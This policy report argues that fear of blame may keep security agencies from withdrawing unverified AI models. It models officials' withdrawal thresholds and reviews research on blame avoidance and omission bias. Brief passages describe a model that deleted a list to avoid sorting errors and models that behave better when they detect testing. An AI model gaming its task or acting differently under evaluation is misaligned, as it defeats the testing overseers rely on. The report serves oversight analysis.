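# Mission Need and Unequal Blame as Barriers to Withdrawing AI Models from Security Agencies

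## The argument and the decision it concerns

Military and intelligence agencies have come to rely on large language models, AI programs that read and write text, for work that people used to do by hand. An agency that loses confidence in a model can stop using it. But the official who gives that order risks being blamed if a mission then fails because the model was unavailable, since investigators can easily identify who made the decision. Keeping a doubtful model is also risky, but the harm may come late or never, and few people may connect it with anyone's decision. This difference in expected blame could lead agencies to keep models they should stop using.

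In a hypothetical but realistic case, an intelligence unit receives several thousand reports a day and uses a language model to decide which ones an analyst sees first. Testers run the model on old reports whose importance they already know. It ranks most of them well but files a few important ones as duplicates, and the reasons it gives do not match the steps in its log. Nobody can tell whether this also happens in live use or the test was poor. A senior official has to decide whether the unit should keep using the model.

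If she withdraws the model, the analysts go back to keyword searches and read less of what comes in. If they miss a warning the following month, an inquiry will find a dated order with her signature on it. If she leaves the model in and it buries the same warning, that report will look much like the thousands of others no analyst opened that day. She will probably notice this difference before she signs anything.

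Step by step, the argument runs:

1. The agency needs the tool. Without it, an operation stops or gets markedly worse.
2. A mission failure after withdrawal is visible, has a date and leads back to the person who withdrew the tool.
3. Harm from keeping the tool is uncertain, and if it comes, responsibility for it spreads over many people, among them the developer, the testers and the users.
4. Officials decide partly by the blame they expect.
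5. Officials therefore demand more evidence of danger before they withdraw a tool than the risks alone would justify.

Each premise is a factual claim that could be false of a given agency. The analysts might manage well enough with keyword searches, inquiries might seldom trace a failure to a missing tool, or officials might care more about the mission than about their own record. The conclusion also holds only if the evidence is of middling strength, a condition the list leaves out. Any official would drop the model if the test proved that it was sabotaging the unit's work, and none would if the test found nothing. Between these extremes, blame can change the outcome by moving the withdrawal threshold, which is the probability of danger above which an official would give up the tool.

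### Who has stated the argument

The argument combines parts that different people have published, mostly for other purposes. One part is the need for the tool, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered in August. It reported that senior officials at the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign communications and helps protect government networks, argued that finding and patching flaws in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Users of a tool know best what it does for them, but they are less well placed to judge whether they could manage without it.

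Something close to the conclusion has official backing. In a strategy memo of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, told its senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The secretary, Pete Hegseth, presented this as a judgment about risks to the country and did not mention blame. But the same memo changes what officials answer for. Hegseth listed testing and the formal authorization of systems among the "blockers" to eliminate, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department's AI office is to rank projects by speed and impact and report monthly to the deputy secretary. The department is to decide whether to fund or drop an AI capability mainly by how much people use it and what it does for the mission.

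A model that thousands of analysts use every day will score well on a measure of use whether or not anyone has established that it is safe. An official who slows a deployment can expect questions within the month, but the memo creates no equivalent monthly report on models that misbehave. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth went further in a speech, saying that the department now treats barriers such as testing and authorization as "operational risks". On that view, a person who delays a model to check it endangers the mission. This supports the claim that blame falls unevenly, at least in stated policy, but it doesn't show how officials respond to that policy.

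Distrust, however, could make withdrawal easier. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, predicted in March that trust would replace capability as the main limit on what security agencies can do with AI (CNAS, 2026). If so, officers who distrust a model will be slow to build operations around it, and a model that no operation depends on is easy to withdraw. The blame problem arises only after an agency has trusted a model enough to depend on it.

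None of these texts discusses the career of the official who decides. The argument's steps about visible failure, scattered responsibility and fear of blame are general claims about government and how people judge one another, and would apply equally to withdrawing a radar or a vaccine.

### Doubtful models and mission-critical systems

Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims, or use of means, that its developers and users did not intend. CNAS distinguishes it from plain unreliability and from compromise by an adversary, since misalignment can arise in training with no enemy involved. It grants, however, that compromised and misaligned models may behave alike and that many of the same checks apply to both. A second article from the think tank, CNAS (2026), published in July, describes a model that was ordered to prevent sorting errors in a list and deleted the list, since an empty list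 contains no errors. Tests can reveal this kind of behavior but have trouble establishing its absence, because they cover a sample of situations and live work brings others. A capable model may also notice signs that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. Test results also become outdated, because developers replace general-purpose models every few months. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, no part of the Pentagon has enough capacity to evaluate generative AI independently at the scale required. In the rest of this report, an "unverified model" is one that may be safe but whose safe behavior in the conditions of use remains unestablished after the available tests.

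US officials use two definitions of "mission-critical." The narrower one comes from the Department of Defense's *Information Assurance (IA) in the Defense Acquisition System* (2004), an instruction that was still on CSIAC's *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an index of the Pentagon's rules. It covers national security systems whose loss would stop combat operations or direct support for them. The lower label, "mission-essential," is for systems that are basic and necessary to the organization's work. The head of a service or defense agency, a combatant commander, or someone either of them appoints decides which systems get these labels.

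The broader definition is the government-wide one in the *mission critical* glossary entry of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes federal security standards. It covers every national security system and any other system whose information, if lost or misused, would have a debilitating effect on an agency's mission. The invented unit's sorting system would qualify from its first day, because US law counts systems for intelligence work as national security systems. Under the Pentagon's definition, it would qualify only if operations stopped without it, and slower reading probably would not stop them. The label alone therefore does not show that an agency needs a tool. In what follows, a system is mission-critical if its loss would stop or seriously degrade an operation that the agency must carry out.

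In the 2004 instruction, the Department of Defense also sorted systems by what happens when they lose availability, so that people cannot use them, or integrity, so that people cannot rely on what is in them. Withdrawing a model reduces availability, while keeping a misaligned one endangers integrity. For the systems most vital to deployed forces, the department called both losses unacceptable. For the next category down, it called loss of integrity unacceptable but loss of availability tolerable for a short time. In that category, the department treated a corrupted tool as worse than an absent one, whereas fear of blame would lead officials to the opposite ranking. The instruction
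 concerns security controls for ordinary software and should not be read as a policy on language models, but an official could still quote it to justify a brief withdrawal.

She could also ask for the contingency plan. Under another Department of Defense rule, the Pentagon's chief information officer keeps an inventory of mission-critical and mission-essential systems, along with contingency plans. If the plan works, the first premise is much weaker.

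### Who can end a system's use

A federal system needs an authorization to operate before it goes into service. NIST's *Approval to Operate* entry defines this as a senior official's decision to let a system run and explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation, based on an agreed set of security and privacy controls. This official, called the authorizing official, has authority to "formally assume responsibility" for operating the system, according to NIST's *authorizing official* entry. The security and privacy controls suit conventional software better than they suit language models. A model that has not been hacked and leaks nothing could satisfy them all and still be misaligned.

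Several other people have a say. Under the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) and the civilian guidance on which it rests, NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, the main powers are these:

| Office | Power over the system |
|---|---|
| Authorizing official | May downgrade or revoke the authorization at any time if the risk warrants it; may not delegate authorization decisions |
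| System owner | Runs the system within the terms of the authorization and carries out its removal |
| Program manager | Oversees tests and reviews, at least yearly, and enforces the authorizing official's decisions |
| Chief information officer of a service or agency | Records agreement or disagreement before anyone authorizes a system of high or very high risk |
| Operational commander | Sets requirements that the system must meet; the head of Strategic Command is also the authorizing official for nuclear command and communications |
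| Department-wide risk committee | May accept a risk for the whole Pentagon, after which a receiving organization may not refuse to deploy the system |
| Secretary of defense (in many other countries, a minister) | Directs all of the above |

The official in the invented case is therefore most likely an authorizing official, and her position gives her reasons both to keep the tool and to withdraw it. The Department of Defense recommends choosing such officials from the senior leadership of the organizations that own the mission, not only from technology offices, so that they weigh mission needs against security. As a result, the person who can revoke a tool's authorization will often come from the organization that would lose the tool. But her annual evaluation covers how well she manages and reduces cybersecurity risk, which gives her some reason to act on a bad test result.

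The signature also weakens the claim that nobody answers for keeping a model. She has explicitly accepted the risk, and the department requires officials to record and track these decisions and make them available to all parties for the life of the system. If the model later causes serious harm, an inquiry will find her name on that document as easily as on an order to withdraw, and it may also find the test report. An official who keeps a tool after a written warning is, if anything, easier to blame than one who never asked for a test, which unfortunately gives officials a reason not to ask.

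Responsibility can still be diluted. NIST allows joint authorizations, in which several officials accept the risk together. When an authorizing official leaves, the successor reviews the file and, if satisfied, signs a new decision that formally transfers accountability. An official who inherited a model may therefore be held accountable for harm that takes three years to appear. The Pentagon authorizes whole systems, while software and outside services below that level go through a lighter assessment. A language model that an agency uses as a service within a larger system may therefore have no separate authorization to revoke.

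It matters whether keeping the model requires a decision. NIST advises agencies to define events that trigger an immediate review, such as new information about a threat or a significant change in a risk assessment. If the unit's agency has defined its triggers broadly enough to include a worrying test result, the official must decide whether the risk is still acceptable. If it hasn't, the authorization can continue, and she never has to sign a decision to keep the model.

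In late 2025, the Pentagon announced a new construct to replace the framework, with continuous automated monitoring instead of periodic checks (Sivesind, 2025, *The Pentagon's Shift to Continuous, Automated Cyber Risk Management*). MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* lists "real-time authority to operate" among its principles. The older instruction was still in the DoD CIO's online library in July 2026, so the powers in the table seem to remain in force for now. Continuous monitoring could bring a fault to an official's attention sooner, but it could also make it harder to tell who decided to keep a doubtful model, and when.

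### Withdrawal and the steps short of it

Withdrawal means ending an agency's operational use of a tool. An official with doubts also has milder options, to which the argument applies less strongly. One is restriction, which keeps the tool in use but limits its tasks or permissions, or has people check its work more closely. For example, the unit could let the model keep ranking reports while analysts read a random sample of those it ranked low. This would limit the damage and produce better evidence than the original test. The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI* recommends building restriction into approval from the start, by accrediting models for specific uses instead of certifying them as safe in general. An agency could then end one use of a model and keep the others.

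Suspension stops use for a time, or for some users, and can be reversed. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Replacement substitutes another tool for the old one. The January memo ought to make this easier, since the Department of War wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release and systems built so that components can be swapped quickly. If agencies reach that pace, they will lose little by giving up one model. But a successor from the same developer may share the training that caused the trouble.

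Because these choices exist, reluctance to withdraw a model does not by itself show that fear of blame is influencing the decision. An official who restricts a doubtful model may have found the best balance of risks or a way to look careful while keeping the tool, and an outsider cannot tell which.

The same difficulty arises over the height of the threshold. Suppose the unit's reports warn of attacks on troops, and analysts working by hand would miss one in ten of the warnings the model catches. An official who cared only about lives and expected no blame would still be right to require strong evidence before giving the model up. Hegseth's claim about speed and alignment is of this kind, and if it is correct, much of the reluctance to drop models needs no further explanation. Blame adds only the amount by which an official's threshold would fall if she expected the same treatment for a death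 caused by withdrawing the model as for one caused by keeping it. Measuring that amount would require holding the harms fixed and changing only who is held responsible for them.

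## How unequal blame changes the evidence an official needs

Only experiments can measure how far blame moves an official's threshold, but theory can show what that depends on. Political scientists have studied how officeholders structure decisions to avoid blame, and economists have modeled officials who worry about looking incompetent. Neither group asked how much evidence such an official would demand before giving up a tool, but a little algebra can extend their work to that question.

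### Why officials avoid blame

The political scientist Kent Weaver gave the theory of blame avoidance its modern form in a 1986 article. When he restated the argument in Brookings' *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), he cited loss aversion, the finding of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people are more sensitive to losses than to equal gains. People also pay more attention to negative information than to positive. An officeholder therefore gains little from a success and loses a good deal from a failure. In the 1986 article, which Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) quote in *Anticipatory and reactive forms of blame avoidance*, Weaver wrote, "Those who fail to avoid blame are likely to find themselves unemployed." An officeholder will often put avoiding blame ahead of her other aims, if only to be able to pursue them later.

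According to Hinterleitner and Sager, the theory applies only to an official who dislikes losses and has goals that blame would threaten, such as promotion, a good reputation or the power to carry out her plans. Only the threat she perceives matters, so an official who considers her position very safe may see none, and could withdraw an AI model as soon as the risks warranted it.

Christopher Hood's book *The Blame Game* (2011) classifies the ways officials protect themselves, and Hinterleitner and Sager use two of his categories to describe what officials do before anything has gone wrong. In "policy strategies," officials choose policies and routines that limit their liability, such as policies whose benefits come early and whose drawbacks come late or are widely spread. Keeping a doubtful AI model distributes benefits and drawbacks in the same way.

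In "agency strategies," officials shift responsibility by delegating a decision, spreading it over many people or putting it off. For example, officials who grant early parole to potentially dangerous criminals frequently rely on expert commissions to back them up. The official in the invented intelligence unit is not allowed to delegate her authorization decision, but she could convene a panel, or order another review and leave the model running during it. Such a delay favors the tool already in use, while a panel might favor either choice.

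Fear of blame pushes an official toward whichever option exposes her less, whether that means acting or doing nothing. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, describes officials who avoid a useful decision because they fear a personal loss, and who then either do nothing or decide something else. With a mission-critical AI model, keeping it is the safer option for her, provided that failures after withdrawal are easier to trace to her than failures from keeping it.

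How often officials act this way is uncertain. *C. Y. A.* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which a manager considers one option best for the organization but deliberately chooses another for self-protection. On average, the managers said that 2.5 of their 10 most important decisions in the past year were defensive. They may well have underreported such decisions or failed to notice them. Still, going by their answers, the motive looks common but not dominant. *On credit and blame*, a research note in the journal *Policy Sciences*, cautions that analysts often cite blame and credit as motives even though nobody understands their components very well.

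### Officials who fear looking incompetent

An official can care about the public and still let criticism sway her. *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) models this as a game between a regulator, the firm she regulates, and outside evaluators such as future employers or professional peers. The firm's costs are equally likely to be low or high, and only the firm knows which. The regulator receives an imperfect signal of the costs. Some regulators read their signals better than others, and each knows how good she is. The regulator then makes either a tough decision, such as opening a review to cut the firm's rates, or a generous one, such as doing nothing. The tough decision is right if costs are low, and the generous one is right if they are high. She wants to decide correctly, but she also wants the evaluators to think she is competent.

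The firm can expose her mistakes, and it does best by threatening to complain when she is wrongly tough and keeping quiet whenever she is generous. Suppose that able regulators read the signal correctly 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and that evaluators start out thinking either kind equally likely. If everyone follows her signal, Leaver's formulas give these results:

- After a tough decision that proves right, evaluators put the chance that the regulator is able at 60%.
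- After a tough decision that proves wrong, they put it at 20%.
- After a generous decision, whose quality they never learn, they leave it at 50%.

A less able regulator who acts tough on a low-cost signal can therefore expect an average rating of 44%, less than the 50% she gets for doing nothing. An able one can expect 56%, so she gains by acting tough. Once regulators care enough about reputation relative to being right, the less able ones begin to ignore some signals that call for toughness. They don't ignore all of them, because if only able regulators were tough, a tough decision would prove ability, and less able regulators would want to make one too.

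Withdrawing an AI model resembles a regulator's tough decision, and leaving it in place resembles a generous one. The analysts and commanders who use the model are in the regulated firm's position, since they notice at once when it is gone and have good reason to complain. The bias toward generosity arises because only wrongly tough decisions are exposed. Leaver showed that it disappears if evaluators learn about every mistake or about none, and that a group exposing only wrongly generous decisions would push regulators to be too tough. Additional informed groups with different interests would probably weaken the bias too.

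The comparison fails in one respect. In Leaver's game, evaluators learn whether a tough decision was right because a rate review reveals the firm's costs. After a withdrawal, they may see a mission fail, but they may never learn whether the model was dangerous, because it is no longer running and does no further harm. In that case, an able official who judged the model correctly cannot prove it. Withdrawal then doesn't attract her as toughness attracted the able regulator, unless testers keep examining the model after the agency stops using it.

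Leaver tested the reputation theory on US state commissions that regulate electricity companies. If commissioners with short terms care more about what outsiders will think of them afterward, longer terms should bring more rate reviews when companies' costs are falling. The rival theory, that companies buy regulators' favor, predicts fewer reviews, because a long relationship makes corruption easier. The data fit the reputation theory. Moving from five-year to six-year terms raised the estimated chance of a review in a given year by about 12 percentage points where operating costs were lowest, and had no effect where they were highest. Each additional year of term was associated with savings of roughly $20 a year for the average household. Leaver (2009), the published version, again rejects the rival theory. This is decent evidence that job terms affect how willing officials are to act, though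 it measures fear of criticism only indirectly, and setting electricity prices is very different from sorting warnings of attack.

### The threshold that serves the public

*The threshold model revisited* describes Pauker and Kassirer's long-standing formula for the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. The doctor should treat if the probability is higher than that and hold off if it is lower. Withdrawing an AI model is like giving a treatment that has side effects, because it helps if the model is dangerous and does damage if it isn't.

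The calculation needs five quantities, all for the same period, say a year:

- q is the added chance of mission failure if the agency withdraws the model.
- L is the cost of that failure.
- p is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- d is the chance that a dangerous model causes serious harm in the period.
- H is the cost of that harm.

Withdrawal has an expected cost of qL. Keeping the model has an expected cost of pdH, since it does serious harm only if it is dangerous and the danger materializes. The public interest favors withdrawal when the second cost is larger, that is, when

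p > qL / (dH).

This is Pauker and Kassirer's rule in different notation. Their threshold is the harm of a needless treatment divided by the sum of that harm and the net benefit of a needed one. Here, the harm of a needless withdrawal is qL and the net benefit of a needed one is dH − qL, so the sum is dH and the threshold is qL/dH.

Suppose that withdrawal adds 5 percentage points to the chance of mission failure (q = 0.05) and that such a failure causes a loss of one unit (L = 1). A dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing serious harm (d = 0.2), which would be a loss of ten units (H = 10). The expected loss is then 0.05 from withdrawal and 2 from keeping a model known to be dangerous, so the public threshold is 0.05/2, or 2.5%.

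Mission need affects the threshold through q and L. If withdrawal added 50 percentage points to the chance of failure instead of 5, the threshold would rise to 25% even if no official feared for her career. The formula assumes that losing the model does the same damage whether or not the model is dangerous. A dangerous model may already be harming the work, in which case losing it does less damage and the true threshold is lower.

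The strength of evidence needed to reach a threshold can be measured by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is not. Multiplying the odds of danger before the evidence by this ratio gives the odds after it. If the official starts from a 1% chance of danger, the odds are 1 to 99, and a ratio of about 2.5 raises the chance to about 2.5%. Failing a mediocre test could provide that much evidence, even if only slightly more than half of dangerous models fail it and a fifth of safe ones do too.

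### The threshold that serves the official

Now take an official who cares only about blame. She replaces the cost of each harm with the punishment she expects if it occurs, which is traceability multiplied by penalty. Traceability is the chance that people attribute a harm, once it has occurred, to her decision. Call it a_w after withdrawal and a_k after keeping, and call the penalties B_w and B_k. Withdrawal then costs her q × a_w × B_w, while keeping the model costs her p × d × a_k × B_k. She withdraws when

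p > (q × a_w × B_w) / (d × a_k × B_k).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* makes a similar substitution. Its threshold for treating a patient depends on how much the doctor would regret failing to give a necessary treatment and how much the doctor would regret giving a harmful one. The more the doctor would regret giving a harmful treatment, the surer the doctor must be that the patient has the disease. The threshold can never exceed 100%, because the formula assumes that treating a sick patient is never a net loss. But withdrawing a truly dangerous model can be a net loss for an official, because she can still be blamed if a mission then fails.

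Suppose an inquiry has an 80% chance of tracing a failed mission to the official's withdrawal order (a_w = 0.8) and a 40% chance of tracing harm from a kept model to her decision to keep it (a_k = 0.4), and the penalties are equal. Her threshold is then 0.04/0.08, or 50%, compared with 2.5% for the public. Starting from the same 1% probability, she needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach 50%. For example, a test would provide that if it caught 99 of every 100 dangerous models and wrongly failed only one in 100 safe ones.

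If a_k is 0.1, the formula gives 2, or 200%. Since no probability exceeds 100%, no evidence will persuade her to withdraw the model. Even if she knew the model was dangerous, she would face a 2% chance of punishment for keeping it and a 4% chance for withdrawing it.

The twentyfold gap between 2.5% and 50% has two sources. People trace harm to a withdrawal twice as often as to a decision to keep, which accounts for a factor of 2. The other factor, of 10, arises because the harm from a dangerous model is ten times as large but the penalty for it is no larger. The two can vary separately:

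| Traceability after keeping (after withdrawal it is 0.8) | Penalty after keeping, compared with after withdrawal | Official's threshold | Likelihood ratio needed from a 1% starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Ten times as large | 2.5% | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | Ten times as large | 5% | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | Ten times as large | 20% | 25 |
| 0.8 | Equal | 25% | 33 |
| 0.4 | Equal | 50% | 99 |
| 0.1 | Equal | 200% | No evidence suffices |

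The argument for unequal blame is mainly about traceability, because it focuses on visible failures and scattered responsibility. In this example, flat penalties, which do not grow with harm, matter more. Under flat penalties, an official whose decisions were all equally traceable would still need a likelihood ratio of 33, because she would consider only the chances of a scandal, not its size.

Penalties are probably fairly flat for the most severe harms, since an agency can dismiss someone only once, but they may vary more for smaller ones. If an ordinary mission failure earns a reprimand and a catastrophe ends a career, B_k exceeds B_w and the gap narrows. Flat penalties can also make an official too ready to withdraw a model. This happens when losing the tool could do more damage than a dangerous model would and the official ignores the size of the harms.

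### Moving to another post

The harm from a kept model may take years to appear, and by then the official may have changed jobs. Suppose this delay halves traceability after keeping the model, from 0.4 to 0.2, while failures after withdrawal still appear before she leaves. With equal penalties, her threshold rises from 50% to 100%. If traceability after keeping falls any further, no amount of evidence would lead her to withdraw the model.

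Leaver's theory gives another reason to expect trouble from short postings. An official gets satisfaction from a good decision while she is in office, but her reputation still affects her after she leaves, so reputation matters relatively more when her term is short. In Leaver's formula, with an interest rate of 5%, reputation weighs about 6.3 times as much as satisfaction for an official with a two-year term and about 2.5 times as much for one with a six-year term. A short posting would therefore make an official more anxious about criticism, while also making her less likely to be criticized for what she leaves behind.

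An official's successor didn't approve the model, so she can withdraw it without admitting a mistake. Keeping it also requires her own signature. Withdrawal is therefore least likely late in an official's posting and may be most likely in the first weeks of a new one.

### Written warnings and tests that nobody orders

A written warning raises both p, because it is evidence of danger, and a_k, because an inquiry can later show that the official knew. Suppose the official with a_k = 0.1, whom no evidence could persuade to withdraw the model, now receives a written report that it has failed a test, with a likelihood ratio of 40. The chance of danger rises from 1% to about 29%. If the report also raises a_k to 0.8, making keeping the model as traceable as withdrawing it, her threshold falls to 25% and she withdraws the model. If someone had told her the same thing without leaving a record, she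 would have kept it.

That is encouraging if the report already exists. But the official often decides whether anyone runs the test, and she can foresee what a bad result would do to her. Suppose that 80% of dangerous models fail the available test and 2% of safe ones do, which gives the ratio of 40. The chance of a failed result is then just under 3%. If the model fails, she will withdraw it and accept the risk of blame for a failed mission. If it passes, she will keep it, with a_k still at 0.1. The expected costs, with a penalty set at one unit, are:

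| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the public | 0.020 | 0.005 |
| Blame for the official | 0.0002 | 0.0012 |

The test would cut the public's expected loss by nearly three quarters and make the official's expected blame almost six times as large. The blame would still be small, but not ordering a test takes little effort. She can simply assign the testers to other work, without concealing or falsifying anything.

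This incentive weakens as decisions to keep a model become easier to trace to her. If an inquiry would hold her responsible for harm whether or not she had ordered a test, she has less to lose from a bad result and something to gain from catching a dangerous model early. With these numbers, she prefers to order the test once a_k exceeds about 0.7. If a passed test protected her completely from later blame, this threshold would fall to about 0.56.

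Good results may not protect officials much. Poul Nielsen and Don Moynihan found that elected officials who saw performance data became more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the data showed poor performance, according to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants — but not so keen on praise*. They studied how politicians judge managers, and test reports on software may have a different effect. If the pattern carries over, an official who orders a test can expect to be blamed if the result is bad but to get little credit if it is good.

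Ignorance also puts her at risk. As Hinterleitner and Sager observe, officials need information to recognize which matters could bring blame, and events often surprise them. A careful official who wants to avoid blame would therefore want to know about the model's faults but prefer not to have them in writing. One might expect people in agencies with this problem to voice many worries about a model informally but run few formal tests of it.

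### Officials who care about the mission too

Few officials care only about blame. Suppose that this one wants to minimize the public's loss and her own expected punishment together, and let w be how heavily a punishment weighs with her, on the scale where a failed mission costs 1 and serious harm from a dangerous model costs 10. With equal penalties her threshold becomes

q(L + a_w × w) / (d(H + a_k × w)).

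| Weight of a punishment (w) | Threshold if a_k = 0.4 | Threshold if a_k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (public interest only) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 16% | 20% |
| 100 | 41% | 101% |
| Blame only | 50% | 200% |

An official with w = 1 minds losing her career as much as a failed mission, which is already rather selfish if missions involve lives. Yet her threshold less than doubles, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 would persuade her. Even certainty would fail to persuade her only if she weighed her own punishment about ten times as heavily as the catastrophe. The dramatic results for pure blame-avoiders are therefore a limit that few people approach, and the effect on a conscientious official may be modest. It can still decide cases in which the evidence is weak, and it could be larger than the table suggests if fear of blame also biases her judgment of p, so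 that she sincerely believes the test was a poor one.

The weight can vary with an official's working conditions. In *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) gave 315 managers in a large organization invented scenarios that varied how authentic their leader seemed and how much psychological safety they had, meaning the sense that people can speak up or admit an error without punishment. Managers made more defensive decisions when both were low. A leader's authenticity made up for missing safety but added nothing where people already felt safe. An official's expectations of her own superior may therefore matter as much as her expectations of an inquiry.

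### Sharing the decision, and restricting the model

When several people share responsibility, the effect depends on which decision they share. If two officials jointly authorize the model and this halves each one's chance of blame for keeping it, a_k falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the threshold of a pure blame-avoider rises from 50% to 100%. If instead an expert panel recommends withdrawal and its advice lowers her chance of blame for withdrawing the model, a_w, from 0.8 to 0.2, her threshold drops to 12.5%. If the same group shares both decisions equally, the threshold doesn't change. Sharing may also fail to protect anyone, since an inquiry can blame every signatory in full.

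The option of restricting the model changes the choice more. Suppose that having analysts check a sample of the model's work adds 1% to the chance of mission failure, compared with 5% for withdrawal, and cuts a dangerous model's chance of causing serious harm from 20% to 5%. Unrestricted use then serves the public interest best only if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 0.7%. Restriction is best from there up to 8%, and withdrawal is best above that. On these numbers, an agency that initially puts the chance of danger at 1% should restrict the model before seeing any bad test result.

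For a pure blame-avoider with a_k = 0.4, restriction becomes attractive when she puts the probability that the model is dangerous at about 13%, far below the 50% she required for withdrawal. She therefore acts much sooner if she can restrict the model. But she then has no reason to withdraw it, because restriction exposes her to so little blame for failed missions that she prefers it to withdrawal even if she is certain that the model is dangerous.

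However, a restriction order is a written record of doubt about the model. If it raises the traceability of later harm from 0.4 to 0.8, the official will wait until the chance of danger reaches 20% before restricting the model, and will withdraw it once the chance passes 80%.

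## Experiments and surveys on blame for acting and for not acting

The threshold formula depends on how penalties and traceability differ between withdrawing a model and keeping it, and both differences have to be estimated from evidence. Psychologists have studied something close to the difference in penalties for decades, mostly by asking students or online volunteers to judge people in invented stories. These studies reveal little about traceability, because researchers have to tell participants who did what. In effect, traceability is 100% for everyone in the stories, so any difference in blame is a difference in penalties.

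### Harm by acting and harm by not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) ran the classic experiments in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*. In one story, John, a club tennis player, is about to play a star in a final. He knows that the star is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. In one ending John recommends the dressing, and in another the star orders it unprompted and John says nothing. Fifty-seven students rated John's morality in each ending on a scale from 0 to −100, and 65% rated his silence as less bad than his recommendation. Only one rated it as worse. In a second story, a witness either lies to the police or tells them nothing, and 68% rated silence as less bad, while nobody rated it as worse.

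Because John's silence might suggest a weaker wish to cheat, a second experiment, with 36 people, had him about to recommend the dressing when the star ordered it first. Nearly everyone agreed that his intentions were the same in both endings, but about a third still judged acting as worse in at least one story. This lower share is probably the better guide to the official's case, since few people would suspect her of wanting a mission to fail.

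In the experiment closest to her position, 48 people imagined themselves as a doctor, a patient and a public health official deciding for many patients. An infection had a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment would prevent this but had a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Other versions swapped the two figures. As the official, participants gave an average rating of −38 to doing nothing when treatment was safer, and −68 to treating when doing nothing was safer, although each mistake added the same 5 percentage points of risk.

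If real penalties followed the same ratio, about 1.8 to 1, an official who cares only about blame, and whose decisions are equally traceable either way, would withdraw a model only once the chance of danger reached 44%, instead of 25%. Starting from a 1% chance, she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 79 instead of 33. This conversion is rough because the ratings are opinions about decisions, not punishments, and their scale has an arbitrary zero. The bias also affected how harshly participants judged a mistake more than it affected what they would do. Most preferred the safer option, whichever it was. They rated the riskier inaction above treatment in 13% of comparisons, and the riskier treatment above inaction in 2%.

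The results from the tennis and witness stories have replicated well. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, gave the stories to 313 Americans online. Each participant read only one ending of each story, so seeing the endings side by side could not have led them to invent a distinction. Participants rated the harmful acts as more immoral than the harmful omissions, by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the person who acted more responsible, by 0.40 to 0.53 standard deviations.

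A meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). With an effect of that size, a person judging a harmful act would be harsher than a person judging a harmful omission about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Some tests showed possible signs of publication bias, so the true average may be smaller.

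*Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an early poster by Yeung, Yay and Feldman on the same research, raised the possibility that the bias weakens when the person has a high responsibility for whoever gets hurt. John has no duty to protect his opponent's health, but an authorizing official has formally accepted the risk of running the system, so people may be less forgiving if she does nothing.

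### Risks that nobody can rule out

*Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) republished a 1990 study about vaccinating an imaginary child. In one experiment, a flu epidemic would kill 10 of every 10,000 children, and a vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Participants stated the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate. Someone who counted all deaths equally would accept 9 in 10,000, but most participants gave a much lower number. A person who stops at 5 in 10,000 counts one death from the vaccine as heavily as two from the flu. Similarly, in the threshold formula, a penalty that is twice as heavy after withdrawal doubles the official's threshold.

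Ritov and Baron also reported on the effect of ambiguity, meaning doubt about facts that would settle the choice if anyone could learn them. Participants became even more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's danger fell on a particular "risk group", although the overall death rate was the same and no test was available to identify the group. Their reluctance did not change when the risk group was for death from the disease. Missing information discouraged action only when it concerned the harm of acting.

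The invented intelligence unit has both kinds of gap. The testers do not know which reports the model will misfile, and nobody knows which warnings the analysts would miss without it. If people reason about AI models as these participants reasoned about vaccines, doubt about the missed warnings will make them much more reluctant to withdraw the model, but doubt about the misfiled reports will hardly make them more reluctant to keep it. This would be a serious distortion, because doubt about what errors a model will make is what makes it unverified.

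In another experiment, Ritov and Baron found that people tolerated less risk from a vaccine when the person deciding would later learn the outcome. This seems to conflict with Leaver's result that a regulator's bias disappears if evaluators learn about every mistake, but the motives differ. Leaver's regulators fear for their reputations, while Ritov and Baron's participants seem to have been anticipating regret. If an agency promised to track what happens after either choice, an official might worry less about unfair criticism and more about regretting the decision.

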